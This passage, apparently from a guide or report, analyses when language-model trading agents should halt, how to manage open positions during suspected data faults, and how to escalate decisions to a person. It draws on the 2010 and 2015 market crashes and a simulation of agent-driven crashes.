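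A rule that stopped only faulty models would be harder to design than a price band. A band needs only a price, but regulators applying this rule would have to know which orders came from models and whether those models were wrong. When many agents sell during a sudden fall, they could be making the same mistake or responding correctly to bad news. If some of them were also market makers, switching them all off would remove their bids, much as the loss of futures prices removed bids for sterling in 2016. A market-wide stop would avoid having to identify the agents, but traders could still rush to sell before it took effect.

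## When to halt

If an agent has checked the clock, the quotes and a second venue and still doesn't know whether a price is right, the usual advice is to stop trading. This is sensible for many agents, but each part of the argument for it can fail. The argument is that exchanges seldom cancel bad trades and a short pause costs little, so any real doubt should be enough to stop new orders.

An agent usually can't cancel a completed trade, but it can often reverse one cheaply. Suppose a false $20 tick leads an agent to sell its 300 shares while the real bid is still $39.98. The shares sell for $39.98 each, so if the agent discovers the error a minute later and buys them back at $40.02, the mistake costs $12. The danger is far greater when a mistaken order has emptied the order book, because the agent then really does sell at $20 and loses $6,000 if it buys back at $40. Buying on a false low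 price is also risky, because an agent that wants $12,000 of stock and believes the price is $20 will order 600 shares and pay about $24,000 at the real price.

Pausing costs little if the agent had no urgent reason to trade. A $12,000 holding in a stock with 40% annual volatility typically gains or loses about $48 in ten minutes. But if the stock is really falling by 1% a minute, the holding loses about $1,150 in that time, and an agent that sold at the start would have avoided most of the loss. Halting can also be expensive halfway through a two-part trade, such as when the agent has bought shares but not yet bought the hedge.

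### How much doubt is enough

The comparison of expected costs for an unconfirmed report also works for halts. Let p now be the probability that the data are wrong, L the loss from acting on false data, and G the gain forgone by a needless halt. Halting is cheaper when

p > G / (G + L)

If a trade would gain $200 on correct data and lose $5,000 on wrong data, the agent should halt when the data are more than 3.8% likely to be wrong. When the agent halts exactly at this threshold, the data will be correct about 25 times in 26. Those 25 needless halts cost $5,000 in total, the same amount that the one justified halt saves. A long record of needless halts therefore doesn't show that the threshold is too low.

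The threshold depends heavily on the two costs, as these invented cases show:

| Situation | G | L | Halt when p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet market, no urgent trade | $20 | $5,000 | 0.4% |
| The example above | $200 | $5,000 | 3.8% |
| A possible fall of 1% a minute for ten minutes | $1,150 | $5,000 | 19% |
| A trade the agent can cheaply reverse | $200 | $12 | 94% |

An operator should estimate these costs separately for each kind of order. Few agents can tell a 2% chance of bad data from a 6% chance, so the operator will also need conditions that ordinary code can check. Examples are a quote older than its age limit, a gap in the sequence numbers, or two independent feeds that disagree by more than a set amount.

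The formula counts only the owner's costs, a simplification that the crash of 6 May 2010 calls into question. It also treats a halt on correct data as a lost opportunity, and a recent simulation casts doubt on that simplification too.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures, jointly investigated the crash. They released preliminary findings on 18 May and a final report on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarizes the final report.

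Investors were already nervous about European government debt. By 2:30 p.m. the Dow Jones index was down about 2.5%. Waiting orders to buy the E-mini, the main futures contract on the S&P 500, had shrunk from $6 billion in the morning to about $2.65 billion.

At 2:32 a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion, apparently to hedge shares it owned. Its program was set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, whereas a sale of similar size that the company had made within the previous year, partly by hand, had taken five hours.

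High-frequency trading firms bought many of the first contracts, then began reselling them. From 2:41 to 2:44 they sold about 2,000 more contracts than they bought, but they traded nearly 140,000 in total. The fund's program responded to the rising volume by selling faster, although much of that volume came from firms that did not intend to hold the contracts. Futures fell about 3% in those minutes.

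The fall then sped up. From 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency firms traded over 27,000 contracts, largely with each other, and kept only about 200 of them. The price dropped another 1.7%. Unfilled buy orders had fallen to $58 million, about 1% of the morning's level.

CME's automatic controls stopped E-mini trading for five seconds at 2:45:28. According to Duffy's (2010) testimony for CME to the US Senate banking committee, the controls acted because several traders had sold 1,100 contracts in about half a second, the price had fallen 12.75 points, and the spread had briefly widened to 6.5 points. Trading resumed at 1056.75, and within three minutes the price reached 1097, a rise of 3.8%.

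The regulators credited the pause with giving traders time to reassess, though buyers might have returned at those prices without it. Prices recovered even though the fund's program kept selling until 2:51. It had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, so it must have sold the other 40,000 or so after that, mostly as prices rose. The shortage of buyers seems to have mattered at least as much as the size of the sale.

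### How firms' own halts spread the crash

Individual shares had their worst falls after the futures had begun to recover. Many firms' trading systems had halted automatically when prices moved too far, and staff had to decide whether to restart them. FOW quotes the regulators' list of what staff considered, which included whether the price moves "could be an artifact of erroneous data", the firm's losses and position limits, and whether its systems could handle the volume. Staff also worried that exchanges might cancel one side of a pair of trades and leave the firm with a position it didn't want.

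Traders had some reason to doubt the data because quotes from the New York Stock Exchange were running late. The regulators concluded that delays were probably not the main cause of the crash, but that uncertainty about data can strongly affect what traders do. Some firms also saw so many kinds of securities falling at once that they took the prices to be real and feared a "cataclysmic event" they had not yet heard about.

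Some firms widened their spreads or offered to trade fewer shares, and others stopped bidding altogether. A few switched to manual trading, which limited them to a handful of securities. Firms that normally filled retail customers' orders themselves sent many of those orders to the exchanges, where they competed for the few remaining bids.

For some shares, the only quotes left were "stub quotes", absurd prices that market makers posted to meet a duty to quote continuously, without expecting anyone to trade at them. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices over 60% away from their 2:40 level. If an agent had sold a $40 stock at $20, the sale would have stood, because the price was only 50% away. Still, over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price.

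The regulators' conclusion is the main argument against halting by default. One firm's withdrawal may make little difference, but if many firms withdraw at once, their separate precautions can cause a liquidity crisis.

### A simulated market of slow agents

Wang and Saxena studied the opposite danger, that agents keep trading when they should stop. They simulated one hour of trading in a single stock worth $100. "Value traders" buy below $100 and sell above it, trading 80 shares a second for each dollar the price is away from $100. Each share of net selling lowers the price by $0.0004 at first, and by up to five times as much when the price becomes volatile.

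The size of a fall in this market is easy to estimate because the price drops until value traders buy shares as fast as the program sells them. For a program that sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second, that happens at $97.50. The simulated fall was 2.6%. A second program, designed to resemble the 2010 flash crash, sells 220,000 shares in five minutes, or about 733 a second. Its estimated fall is 9.2%, which matches the simulation.

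The 400 agents each hold 300 shares and make one decision every 240 seconds, the time TradingAgents needed. They buy or sell with the same probabilities as the three language models in the earlier headline tests. Together they own the same 120,000 shares as the smaller program, but they can sell them all within four minutes, so a false headline is enough to crash this market.

The table shows the deepest fall, averaged over 50 runs with 400 agents that follow DeepSeek's decisions. The fast path blocks new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall within one minute. The hard limits cap each position at 300 shares and stop an agent from trading once it has lost 3% of a full position. They don't sell the agent's shares, because a version that did made crashes far worse.

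| Controls | False headline | Smaller sell program | 2010-sized crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second source required for news | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Fast path only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Fast path and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The agents nearly doubled the 2010-sized crash, but either the fast path or the hard limits was enough to remove that effect. A second source helped only with the false headline, because in the other two cases the agents were reacting to real prices. With hard limits alone, a flash crash (a fall of at least 5%) still occurred in 6% of the headline runs, because many agents sold before they had lost anything.

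The 17.3% figure depends on the model. Gemini's agents deepened the same crash only to 10.8%, and Luna's had no effect because Luna doesn't sell on price changes alone. Each probability also comes from just nine answers per situation. When Wang and Saxena resampled those answers, most results for DeepSeek fell between 15.8% and 18.1%.

The rule that stops orders should be fast, but a faster model proposing those orders can make a crash worse. When DeepSeek's agents decided every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the crash deepened to 35.9% because they sold sooner as prices fell. With the fast path and hard limits, the crash was again 9.2%.

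### Why the exchange pause didn't start

Wang and Saxena also added the US price-band rule for large stocks. A false headline with 200 or 400 agents never triggered an exchange pause in 300 runs. The agents' orders arrived over four minutes, slowly enough for the band to fall with the price. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the price still dropped 8.2%, and the agents' owners lost 4.8% of their holdings.

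The 2010-sized crash was fast enough to trigger two trading pauses per run. With 400 DeepSeek agents, the pauses reduced the fall from 17.3% to 12.9%, still well above the 9.2% without agents. An operator who relies on the exchange to stop a bad sequence of trades may therefore get help too late or not at all.

### Halting after true bad news

A halt could trap an owner in a stock that is really losing value. To test this, the simulation cut the stock's true value by 8%, to $92. Without controls, 400 agents pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, to about $82 or $83. Their owners ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind investors who held. With the fast path and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of $92.

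On a $30,000 position, that shortfall is roughly $1,260 to $1,770. In the threshold formula, G was negative because the halt saved money even though the news was true. An agent in this market should have halted even if it was certain its data were right.

This result depends on the value traders, who know the new value at once and keep buying until the price returns to it. Nobody knows that value in a real crash. If a stock keeps falling for days as bad news emerges, agents that sold in the first few minutes do better than those that halted.

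### The price of false halts

The fast path sometimes halts trading in a calm hour because the agents' own orders move the price. It triggers when the price falls by more than three standard deviations of the normal one-minute price change, and Wang and Saxena also tried a threshold of five. In the last column, each halt counts as lasting the full ten minutes.

| Agents | Trigger | False halts per calm hour | Share of the hour lost |
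|---|---|---|---|
| 400 DeepSeek | 3 standard deviations | 0.6 | 10% |
| 400 DeepSeek | 5 standard deviations | 0.2 | 3% |
| 400 Gemini | 3 standard deviations | 2.4 | 40% |
| 400 Gemini | 5 standard deviations | 1.5 | 25% |

Losing 40% of a calm hour to halts would be unacceptable for many strategies. The looser trigger reduces the lost time and, with the hard limits in place, still kept the fall in every shock within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents. It therefore seems the better starting point for an agent that trades often. An agent that makes one decision a day can tolerate the tighter trigger.

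An operator should calculate the triggers separately for each stock. For a $40 stock with 40% annual volatility, one standard deviation over 60 seconds is about five cents, so the two triggers are falls of about 15 and 26 cents. If price changes followed a normal distribution, a minute with a 15-cent fall would occur about once every two trading days. Large moves are more common in practice, especially near the opening and the close, so the operator should also count how often each trigger would have fired in past data.

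### How far the simulation applies

The simulated shocks were all false headlines or real selling, and none involved a corrupted price. A false $20 tick would probably trigger the fast path and stop the agent, but a frozen feed would not trigger it because it shows no fall. As simulated, the fast path also does not respond to a false rise. An operator would need to add a check on the age of the latest price and a trigger for sharp rises. Wang and Saxena recommend more triggers than they simulated, including a sudden widening of the spread.

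The agents are also wealthier than most real ones. Wang and Saxena point out that 1,500 agents could crash a market five times deeper, and that this number is about 1% of Robinhood's agentic accounts. But they would hold $45 million of one stock, nearly a fifth of the $250 million in all of Robinhood's agentic accounts. If the average balance is perhaps $1,700, it would take about 26,000 accounts to own that much.

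Real agents don't all run on the same schedule. When each simulated agent had its own decision cycle of between one and ten minutes, 400 agents caused a flash crash in 13% of the headline runs, compared with every run when they all shared a schedule. With 600 agents, the figure rose to 97%, so varied schedules raise the number of agents needed to cause a crash but don't prevent crashes.

### Suppliers and takers of liquidity

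The 2010 crash seems to show that halts cause crashes, but in the simulation halts prevented them. The results differ because different kinds of traders halted. In 2010, firms that supplied liquidity withdrew their bids. The simulated agents took liquidity, and most of the orders their halt blocked during a fall were sell orders. The value traders had no such controls and kept buying throughout.

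One of Wang and Saxena's robustness checks comes close to reproducing the 2010 problem. With no agents in the market, halving the number of value traders deepened the 2010-sized crash from 9.2% to 18.4%. Removing half of these buyers did about as much harm as adding 400 agents that sold.

The mutual fund's program, which was taking liquidity, should also have halted during the 2010 crash. It kept selling while futures fell 3% in a few minutes. A rule to stop after a 1% fall within a minute would probably have halted it before the worst of the crash.

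For a market maker, the threshold formula will often favour withdrawal. A short halt costs it a little spread income, while a wrong quote exposes it to large losses against faster traders. Every market maker can reach that conclusion at the same time, and the formula leaves out the cost to everyone else. A market maker that doubts its data can instead quote a wider spread for fewer shares. If it replaces a bid for 500 shares at $39.98 with one for 100 shares at $38, it limits its possible loss and still leaves a bid for anyone who has to sell.

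Whether to halt also depends on the likely cause of the doubt. If a market maker's own feed has failed and everyone else's is working, it can withdraw completely with little effect on the market. If every feed shows the same violent move, its competitors are probably considering a halt as well, so a reduced quote is more valuable. Most retail agents take liquidity and trade small amounts, so halting by default is reasonable for them. The case for halting is weaker for an agent that mainly buys during falls, because its halt removes a buyer.

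### Few published designs can halt quickly

Wang and Saxena checked 15 published designs for language-model traders against a list of controls. Two reviewers scored each paper separately and agreed on 126 of 135 ratings. None of the papers describes a way to stop orders without waiting for a model to respond.

Three designs received partial credit for reaction speed. QuantAgent can raise an alert when volatility is abnormal, but several models then have to exchange messages. TradingAgents has risk agents that can override a trade, but only after a debate. TradingGroup lets its user set loss thresholds but cannot detect a market shock.

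The released code can have weaker safeguards than the papers describe. Seven of the designs have public code, and none of it enforces position or loss limits outside the model. The stop-loss value in TradingAgents is a field that the model fills in when it writes its report. QuantAgent's code contains neither the risk agent nor the stop-loss that its paper describes.

None of the seven programs can send an order to a broker, so the missing controls do no damage until someone connects a program to an account. Commercial products may have better controls. FinAgent Orchestration's Robinhood program, for example, runs risk checks on each proposed order, though that isn't the same as halting. Controls are probably missing outside research too, since Wang and Saxena cite a Wolters Kluwer survey in which 72% of US banks had no kill switches or failure-reporting procedures for their AI models.

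### What a halt should cover

A halt should at least block new orders, including any that the model decided on before the halt began. The safest place to block them is in ordinary code between the model and the broker. The model can then keep reading feeds and gathering evidence, but nothing it writes can reach the market.

Resting orders, those already waiting in the book, need a separate rule. If an agent has a bid at $39 and the stock is really collapsing, someone will sell to it at $39 as the price falls, even though the agent has halted. Wang and Saxena recommend cancelling all resting orders that aren't essential. The agent should then ask the broker for a list of live orders, because a fault that affects the feed may also delay the cancellations.

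The halt should cover every order that depends on the doubtful information:

| What looks wrong | Orders to stop |
|---|---|
| One odd tick in one stock | That stock, and any options or funds whose prices depend on it |
| Many stocks freeze or show the same price | Everything the agent trades using that feed |
| An unconfirmed report about one company | That company |
| An unconfirmed report about the whole market | Everything |
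| Holdings that don't match the agent's own trades | Everything in the account |

A false price for one stock can also affect orders in others if the agent sizes orders by the value of its account. Suppose an agent has $8,000 in cash and 300 shares worth $40 each, and it puts 10% of the account into each new position. A false tick of $80 raises the apparent value of the account from $20,000 to $32,000, so the agent's next order in an unrelated stock is for $3,200 instead of $2,000. An agent that sizes orders this way should either stop all new orders or calculate the account's value from the last trusted price.

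### When to resume

The fast path in the simulation ends after ten minutes. That worked because the selling lasted ten minutes at most, but real faults can last much longer. CME's 2025 outage lasted about ten hours, and LUNA's price on Venus was wrong for nearly six. A timer should therefore set the earliest time an agent may resume, and the agent should still have to pass other checks before it does.

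Waiting for the price to return to its old level is a bad test. After a true revaluation it may never return, and the agent would stay halted indefinitely. Better evidence comes from the feed itself. Before it resumes, ordinary code can confirm that:

- new ticks have recent event times and no missing sequence numbers
- at least two independent sources agree on the current price, whatever it is
- any exchange pause has ended
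- the agent's holdings and live orders match the broker's records

The test for resuming should be stricter than the test for halting. Wang and Saxena recommend this arrangement, which is called hysteresis. Suppose an agent halts when its estimate of p rises above 3.8%, and the estimate then moves back and forth between 3% and 5%. With a single threshold, the agent would repeatedly stop and restart, and it could send an order each time it restarted. If it has to wait until p falls below 1% before resuming, it stays halted.

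A strict test for resuming can, however, keep an agent halted too long. In the invented example of sudden 2% falls, the chance of a data error was still about 8% after a second venue had confirmed the fall and the price had stayed down for five minutes. With a possible loss of $5,000, staying halted is then worthwhile only if further waiting costs less than about $430. The operator should therefore let the agent resume at a higher chance of error as the cost of waiting grows, or set a time after which a person has to decide.

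When the agent resumes, it should discard its old decisions and start again from current prices, with smaller orders at first. Wang and Saxena also recommend replaying the day with clean data after a serious shock to find out which signals were corrupted. An agent that learns from experience should store that day's lessons separately until someone has checked them. Otherwise it may learn to treat a false price as normal.

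If thousands of agents halt during the same fall and restart exactly ten minutes after it, their orders could arrive in a single burst. Adding a random extra delay of a few minutes to each restart would probably help. Wang and Saxena didn't test staggered restarts, but they found that spreading out the agents' decisions made crashes much rarer with 400 agents.

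## What to do with open positions

A halted agent sends no new orders, but its owner still gains or loses money on whatever it holds. With annual volatility of 40%, the 300 shares at $40 from the earlier example will typically gain or lose about $119 over the next trading hour and about $300 over a full day. The agent can hold the shares, hedge them, sell them gradually or sell them all at once.

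The table compares these actions over one hour in a calm market, where the bid is $39.98 and the ask is $40.02. The hedge is an index fund whose returns have a 0.6 correlation with the stock's.

| Action | Typical gain or loss in the next hour | Cost of reversing it after a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | $119 | None |
| Hedge | $95 | A dollar or two |
| Sell evenly over the hour | $68 | About $12 |
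| Sell at once | None | About $12 |

An agent with a doubtful feed doesn't know whether the market is calm enough to sell at once. If a mistaken order has used up the bids, an immediate sale could cost thousands of dollars. A limit order to sell at $39.90 would prevent that loss, but it would fill if the alarming price was false and probably not fill if the fall was real. The agent would therefore mostly sell when it had no need to.

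Selling gradually reduces the agent's risk and helps it check the feed. Suppose the feed shows $20, the agent sells one share, and the broker reports a price of $39.98. The feed is then almost certainly wrong, and the test cost a few cents.

Splitting a sale into smaller orders can also reduce the damage when many agents sell at once. Wang and Saxena found that a false headline crashed their simulated market in about nine out of ten runs when 200 agents each sold everything in one order. When each agent split its sale into four orders over one decision cycle, no runs crashed. With 400 agents, every run crashed even when the orders were split.

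### How much risk a hedge removes

An agent can hedge a holding by selling short a related instrument, such as an index fund. If its account doesn't allow short selling, it may be able to buy a put option or a fund designed to rise when the index falls.

Suppose the agent sells short h dollars of the fund for each dollar of stock. If the stock's volatility is σₛ, the fund's is σ_f and their correlation is c, the variance of the combined return is

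σₛ² − 2hcσₛσ_f + h²σ_f²

An agent can hedge a stock by selling short h dollars of a fund for each dollar of stock it holds. The standard deviation of its profit or loss per dollar of stock is smallest when h = cσₛ/σ_f, where σₛ and σ_f are the volatilities of the stock and the fund, and c is the correlation between their returns. The standard deviation is then σₛ√(1 − c²). If the stock's volatility is 40%, the fund's is 20% and the correlation is 0.6, h is 1.2, so an agent holding $12,000 of the stock should sell short $14,400 of the fund.

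| Correlation | Share of the standard deviation that remains |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 95% |
| 0.6 | 80% |
| 0.9 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 14% |

Even an index hedge with a 0.9 correlation to the stock leaves nearly half the risk, and it does little to protect against bad news that affects only one company. A put option on the stock itself would cover such news, but it costs more, and the agent may have to judge its price from the same suspect feed. The agent should price any hedge from a source that doesn't share the fault, such as a separate futures feed when the stock feed has frozen.

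A needless hedge can be expensive to undo. If the agent buys three put contracts, each covering 100 shares, at $1.20 a share and can resell them only at $1.00, it loses $60. An index fund has a much smaller spread, but timing matters more. If the agent sells short $14,400 of the fund after a 5% market fall and the market then regains its old level, the hedge loses about $758, which cancels much of the recovery in the shares. An agent that hedges near the bottom of a flash crash therefore makes part of a temporary loss permanent.

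### When a false price sets the size of the hedge

Suppose an agent holds 120 shares worth $100 each, but the feed shows $50. The $12,000 position appears to be worth $6,000, so a hedge sized by that value covers only half of the position. If the feed shows $200 instead, the hedge is twice as large as it should be.

If k is the size of the hedge as a multiple of the correct size, the remaining standard deviation is

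σₛ√(1 − c² + c²(1 − k)²)

If the correlation is 0.9, a correctly sized hedge leaves 44% of the original risk, and one half that size leaves 63%. A hedge twice the correct size leaves 100% at any correlation, so the agent pays for it without reducing its risk.

A program that continually adjusts its hedge can also lose money on a brief error. It would buy back half the hedge when the false $50 tick arrived and sell it again after the correction, paying the spread each time. Ordinary code should block these adjustments while the price is in doubt.

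Sizing the hedge from the last trusted price avoids that mistake, but if the shares really have halved, the hedge is twice as large as it should be. When the agent can't tell which price is right, it can weight the two possible values of the holding by their probabilities. With a 70% chance that the holding is worth $12,000 and a 30% chance that it is worth $6,000, it would size the hedge for $10,200. This minimizes the expected variance if the volatilities and correlation are the same in both cases.

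### How stop-losses crashed a simulated market

A stop-loss is an order to sell once the price falls to a set level. It may protect an agent whose model is slow or mistaken, but Wang and Saxena found that it was disastrous when many agents used it. When every agent automatically sold its shares after losing 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of the 450 shocks they simulated.

The 50 exceptions were probably the runs in which Luna's agents faced the smaller sell program. That program alone lowers the price by less than 3%, and Luna's agents don't add to the fall, so the price wouldn't have reached the trigger.

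The first stop-loss sales lower the price enough to trigger others, which lower it further. One agent's sale of 300 shares lowers the $100 price by about 12 cents in a calm market, and by up to 60 cents once volatility has risen. If all 400 agents sold their 120,000 shares in the same second, the price would fall by $48 even at the calm-market rate. At a price of $50, the value traders would need about 30 seconds to buy that many shares. The smaller sell program sold the same number of shares but did far less damage because it spread the sales over ten minutes.

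With the fast path switched on, the 2010-sized crash still became a collapse in all 150 runs, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. Wang and Saxena therefore designed their loss limit to halt the agent's trading rather than sell its shares. A halted agent adds no further selling, so the value traders have time to bring the price back.

Results from other models differ on how easily such cascades start. *Excitability of High-Frequency Positive Feedback* (2026) treats stop-losses as a range of loss tolerances across the market, and shows that under some conditions a fast shock, such as a false report, can trigger a cascade. In *Herding and Liquidity in Order-Book Markets. II* (2026), by contrast, forced sales by traders who had borrowed money added almost nothing to the stress. The price in that model returns to fundamental value, so forced sellers can get out near a fair price.

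The disagreement is smaller than it looks. In the main test of *Herding and Liquidity*, the initial stress was too weak to force any borrower to sell, but a direct shock did set off the selling spiral. Wang and Saxena's market also returns to fundamental value, but stop-loss sales arrive faster than value traders can buy.

Evidence from crypto markets suggests that forced sellers often trade at the worst time. *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade* (2026) examined seven cascades on Binance and found that in all of them, sales moved the price more than usual, by a factor of 1.2 to 3.5.

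### When one account may still need to sell

Wang and Saxena changed the rule for all 400 agents at once, so their result doesn't show that one owner would do better without a stop-loss while everyone else kept theirs. A single 300-share stop-loss would barely move the simulated price, and an owner who sold at $97 before the others would avoid most of the collapse. Each owner therefore has a reason to sell first, but if they all try, most of them sell far below $97.

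The objection is strongest for an account with borrowed money, which the simulation didn't test. *CrashGym* (2026), a set of simulated crashes for language-model agents, includes a trader that borrows. The program calculates the trader's equity (cash plus the value of its holdings) at the latest price and forces sales if equity is too low. Those sales can lower the price and force more sales at the next step.

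Suppose the owner of the 300 shares has borrowed $8,000 against them, and the broker requires equity of at least 25% of the holding's value. The account reaches that limit at $35.56 a share, after a fall of only 11%. If the agent sells 120 shares at $38 and uses the proceeds to repay part of the loan, the limit for the remaining shares drops to $25.48. Selling some shares early may be better than letting the broker choose when to sell them.

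The agent should know the price at which a forced sale would begin and which feed the broker uses to trigger the sale, which mattered in the case of USDe on Binance. Borrowing less beforehand protects the agent more reliably than trying to sell in time.

### Hedges and stop-losses on 24 August 2015

US stocks opened sharply lower on Monday 24 August 2015 after falls in overseas markets. According to an SEC staff research note, whose summary appears in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, the E-mini future had fallen by its 5% limit before the market opened, and trading in it was paused from 9:25 to 9:30. The S&P 500 fund SPY was down 7.8% by 9:35 but had recovered past its opening price by 9:40.

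Stop-losses added to the selling. *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* (Wilson, Pearson and colleagues, 2016), an NYSE report, found that market orders in NYSE stocks covered 6.5 times as many shares as usual in the first half-hour of trading. Many of these orders seem to have begun as stop-losses. One financial adviser had set stops 15% below earlier prices, but his clients' funds sold about 30% down (InvestmentNews, *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, 2016). The NYSE later stopped accepting stop-loss orders.

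Hedges failed partly because funds and the shares they held stopped trading at different times. By 9:35, the NYSE had opened trading in only 38% of its S&P 500 companies, although their shares were trading on other venues. Exchanges paused trading in individual stocks and funds 1,278 times that day, and 83% of those pauses were in funds and similar products, according to the SEC passages in National Law Review's *SEC Calls for Enhanced Scrutiny of Exchange-traded Funds (ETFs)*.

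Near-identical funds also diverged in price. SPY traded above the value of its holdings until 9:37, while IVV, which tracks the same index, traded at a substantial discount to SPY until 9:43. An agent that held IVV and had sold SPY short would have looked almost perfectly hedged on the previous Friday. On Monday morning, selling its IVV shares would have raised much less than it needed to buy back the SPY shares.

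The equal-weight S&P 500 fund RSP had an even larger gap. An analyst quoted in InvestmentNews' *Wild market volatility puts fresh focus on workings of ETFs* said it traded below $50 although its underlying shares never fell below $71. An agent holding 100 shares of RSP could have seen a paper loss of more than $2,100 on top of any fall in the underlying stocks. A short position in SPY would have offset much of the fall in the stocks but not this discount. RSP also traded only in bursts of 15 to 30 seconds between pauses for nearly an hour, so the agent could not have relied on being able to adjust its position.

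The instruments that seemed best for hedging were often the ones that stopped trading. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, divided funds into four groups by their correlation with the S&P 500. Funds in the most correlated group were 21 times as likely to pause as those in the least correlated. Short selling also became harder because restrictions took effect in more than 2,000 securities.

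Comparing a fund with the official S&P 500 index could also have misled an agent. The index used each NYSE company's Friday closing price until its stock opened on the NYSE, so SPY looked too cheap against the partly stale index. Wilson and colleagues report that market makers' automatic safeguards probably treated real price gaps as data errors and stopped those firms from trading. This removed bids that might have narrowed the gaps.

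An agent should check whether both sides of its hedge can be traded before it changes either one. If trading in the fund it owns is paused, closing a short position in SPY would leave the fund unhedged. Keeping the short position would preserve the hedge against a wider market fall, though the account might need spare cash if the two prices temporarily diverge.

### When an exchange cancels one leg

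A hedge or a matched purchase and sale has two trades, called legs. An exchange can cancel one leg under its rules for erroneous trades while the other stands. Wilson and colleagues give the example of a market maker that buys 100 shares of a fund at $96.00 and sells them at $96.10, for a profit of $10. If the exchange cancels the purchase after the fund has reached $103, the firm is short 100 shares and has a paper loss of $690.

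Few trades were cancelled on 24 August, but market makers told the NYSE that they allowed for the risk of cancellation when setting prices. After the exchange voided trades in January 2023, the lawyer Gary DeWaal said in Katten's *Bloomberg Speaks with Gary DeWaal on NYSE Glitch Implications* that traders often adjust other positions automatically after a trade, so a cancellation leaves them with adjustments that no longer make sense.

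The London Metal Exchange cancelled nickel trades in March 2022. *Central Clearing and Trade Cancellation* (2024) found that this prevented defaults by members of the exchange's clearing house but left other market participants with losses. A UK court upheld the exchange's power to cancel trades, which makes future cancellations more likely, according to the paper.

An agent can create the same problem by removing a hedge too soon. Suppose it sells its 300 shares during a crash and immediately closes the short index position that protected them. If the exchange cancels the share sale, the agent owns the shares again without a hedge. Keeping the hedge until the sale is final would avoid this, but if the sale stands, the agent will have held an unwanted short position while it waited. Waiting makes sense only if the sale price was far enough from the reference price that the exchange could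 realistically cancel the sale.

Ordinary code should record which trades belong together, so that a cancellation notice for one leg immediately prompts a check of the other.

### Matching the action to the position

These are starting points for a small account. They assume the agent has already blocked new orders from its model and that ordinary code controls any exceptions.

| Position | Suspected fault | Action | Reason |
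|---|---|---|---|
| Shares bought without borrowing | One odd tick, or a feed frozen for a few minutes | Hold | The likely loss in a few minutes is small, and a sale may meet an empty order book |
| Shares bought without borrowing | A feed frozen for hours while other markets move | Hedge part of the holding, using an independent price | This reduces market risk without needing an exact price for the stock |
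| Shares bought without borrowing | An unconfirmed report about the company | Hold, or sell part of a holding that is too large to risk | An index hedge won't cover bad news about one company |
| Shares bought without borrowing | A violent fall on every feed | Hold, with no automatic stop-loss sale | Other holders may be selling at the same triggers, and a late hedge could lock in the low |
| Shares bought with borrowed money | Any fault that could lead to a forced sale | Add cash, or sell gradually with price limits | The broker may otherwise sell at the worst time |
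| A short position | A sharp rise that may be real | Buy back part with a price limit | The possible loss has no upper limit |
| A hedged fund | The fund or its hedge is paused | Leave both legs in place and keep spare cash | Closing one leg restores the risk that the hedge was meant to remove |
| A two-part trade with only one leg complete | Doubt about either price | Complete or reverse it, using a price limit | Halting halfway leaves a position that nobody chose |
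| A hedge with one cancelled leg | The agent's record no longer matches the broker's | Recheck the holdings, then replace the missing leg or close the other | The remaining leg may now add risk |
| Shares the owner wants to sell | A fall confirmed by independent sources and company news | Sell at once, with a price limit | The price is probably real, and waiting may cost more |

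## When to escalate to a person

Some decisions remain hard after an agent has halted, such as whether to sell a holding when two sources confirm a fall in its price that nobody can explain. The agent can then escalate the decision to a person. An escalation has four parts: a trigger, the evidence sent to the person, a deadline for the answer, and a default action for the agent to follow until someone answers.

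An operator should choose the default first, because the person may be asleep or away. The right one depends on the trigger:

| Trigger | Deadline | Default until someone answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two sources still disagree after ten minutes | End of the trading day | Stay halted and keep the holding |
| Holdings don't match the broker's records | None | Send no orders from the account |
| An account with borrowed money nears a forced sale | A few minutes | Sell a set number of shares with a price limit |
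| The agent is ready to resume after a long halt | None | Stay halted |

The deadline for a reply depends on how soon waiting becomes harmful. In the earlier example of 300 shares held with an $8,000 loan, the broker forces a sale at $35.56. If the price is $38 and falling by 1% a minute, the owner has about six and a half minutes to read the message, decide and reply. Many owners would miss that deadline, so the agent's default action has to be good enough to use without their reply.

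### A message about 300 shares

Suppose the $20 tick arrives at 4:42 a.m. Eastern time, when no price bands apply. If a second exchange still shows a bid near $40, the tick is probably an error, and the agent can stay halted and report it in the morning. If the second exchange shows the fall too, the agent has a reason to wake the owner with a message like this:

| Part | Message |
|---|---|
| Decision | Choose by 9:20 a.m. whether to keep or sell your 300 shares |
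| What changed | The price went from $40.00 to $20.00 in one tick at 4:42 a.m. It is now $20.60 |
| Amount at stake | $12,000 at the last trusted price, $6,180 at the current one |
| Signs that the fall is real | A second exchange reports trades near $20 |
| Signs that it isn't | Only 700 shares have traded, and the company has published nothing |
| Not known | Whether both prices came through the same vendor |
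| Already done | The program blocked new orders and cancelled one waiting bid |
| If you don't answer | The agent keeps the shares and sends no orders |

When the owner opens the message, it should show the current price. *AllPath* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes a language-model agent that trades pretend money at live prices. Its approval screen shows the price at the trigger, the live price, the difference between them and whether the market is open. Approval links work once and expire after 24 hours. That is far too long for a stock that has just halved, so permission to sell should also lapse if the price moves by more than a set amount.

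Accurate labels matter too. An AllPath screen once showed the time an order was submitted as the time of the trade, which led to a 17-hour misunderstanding.

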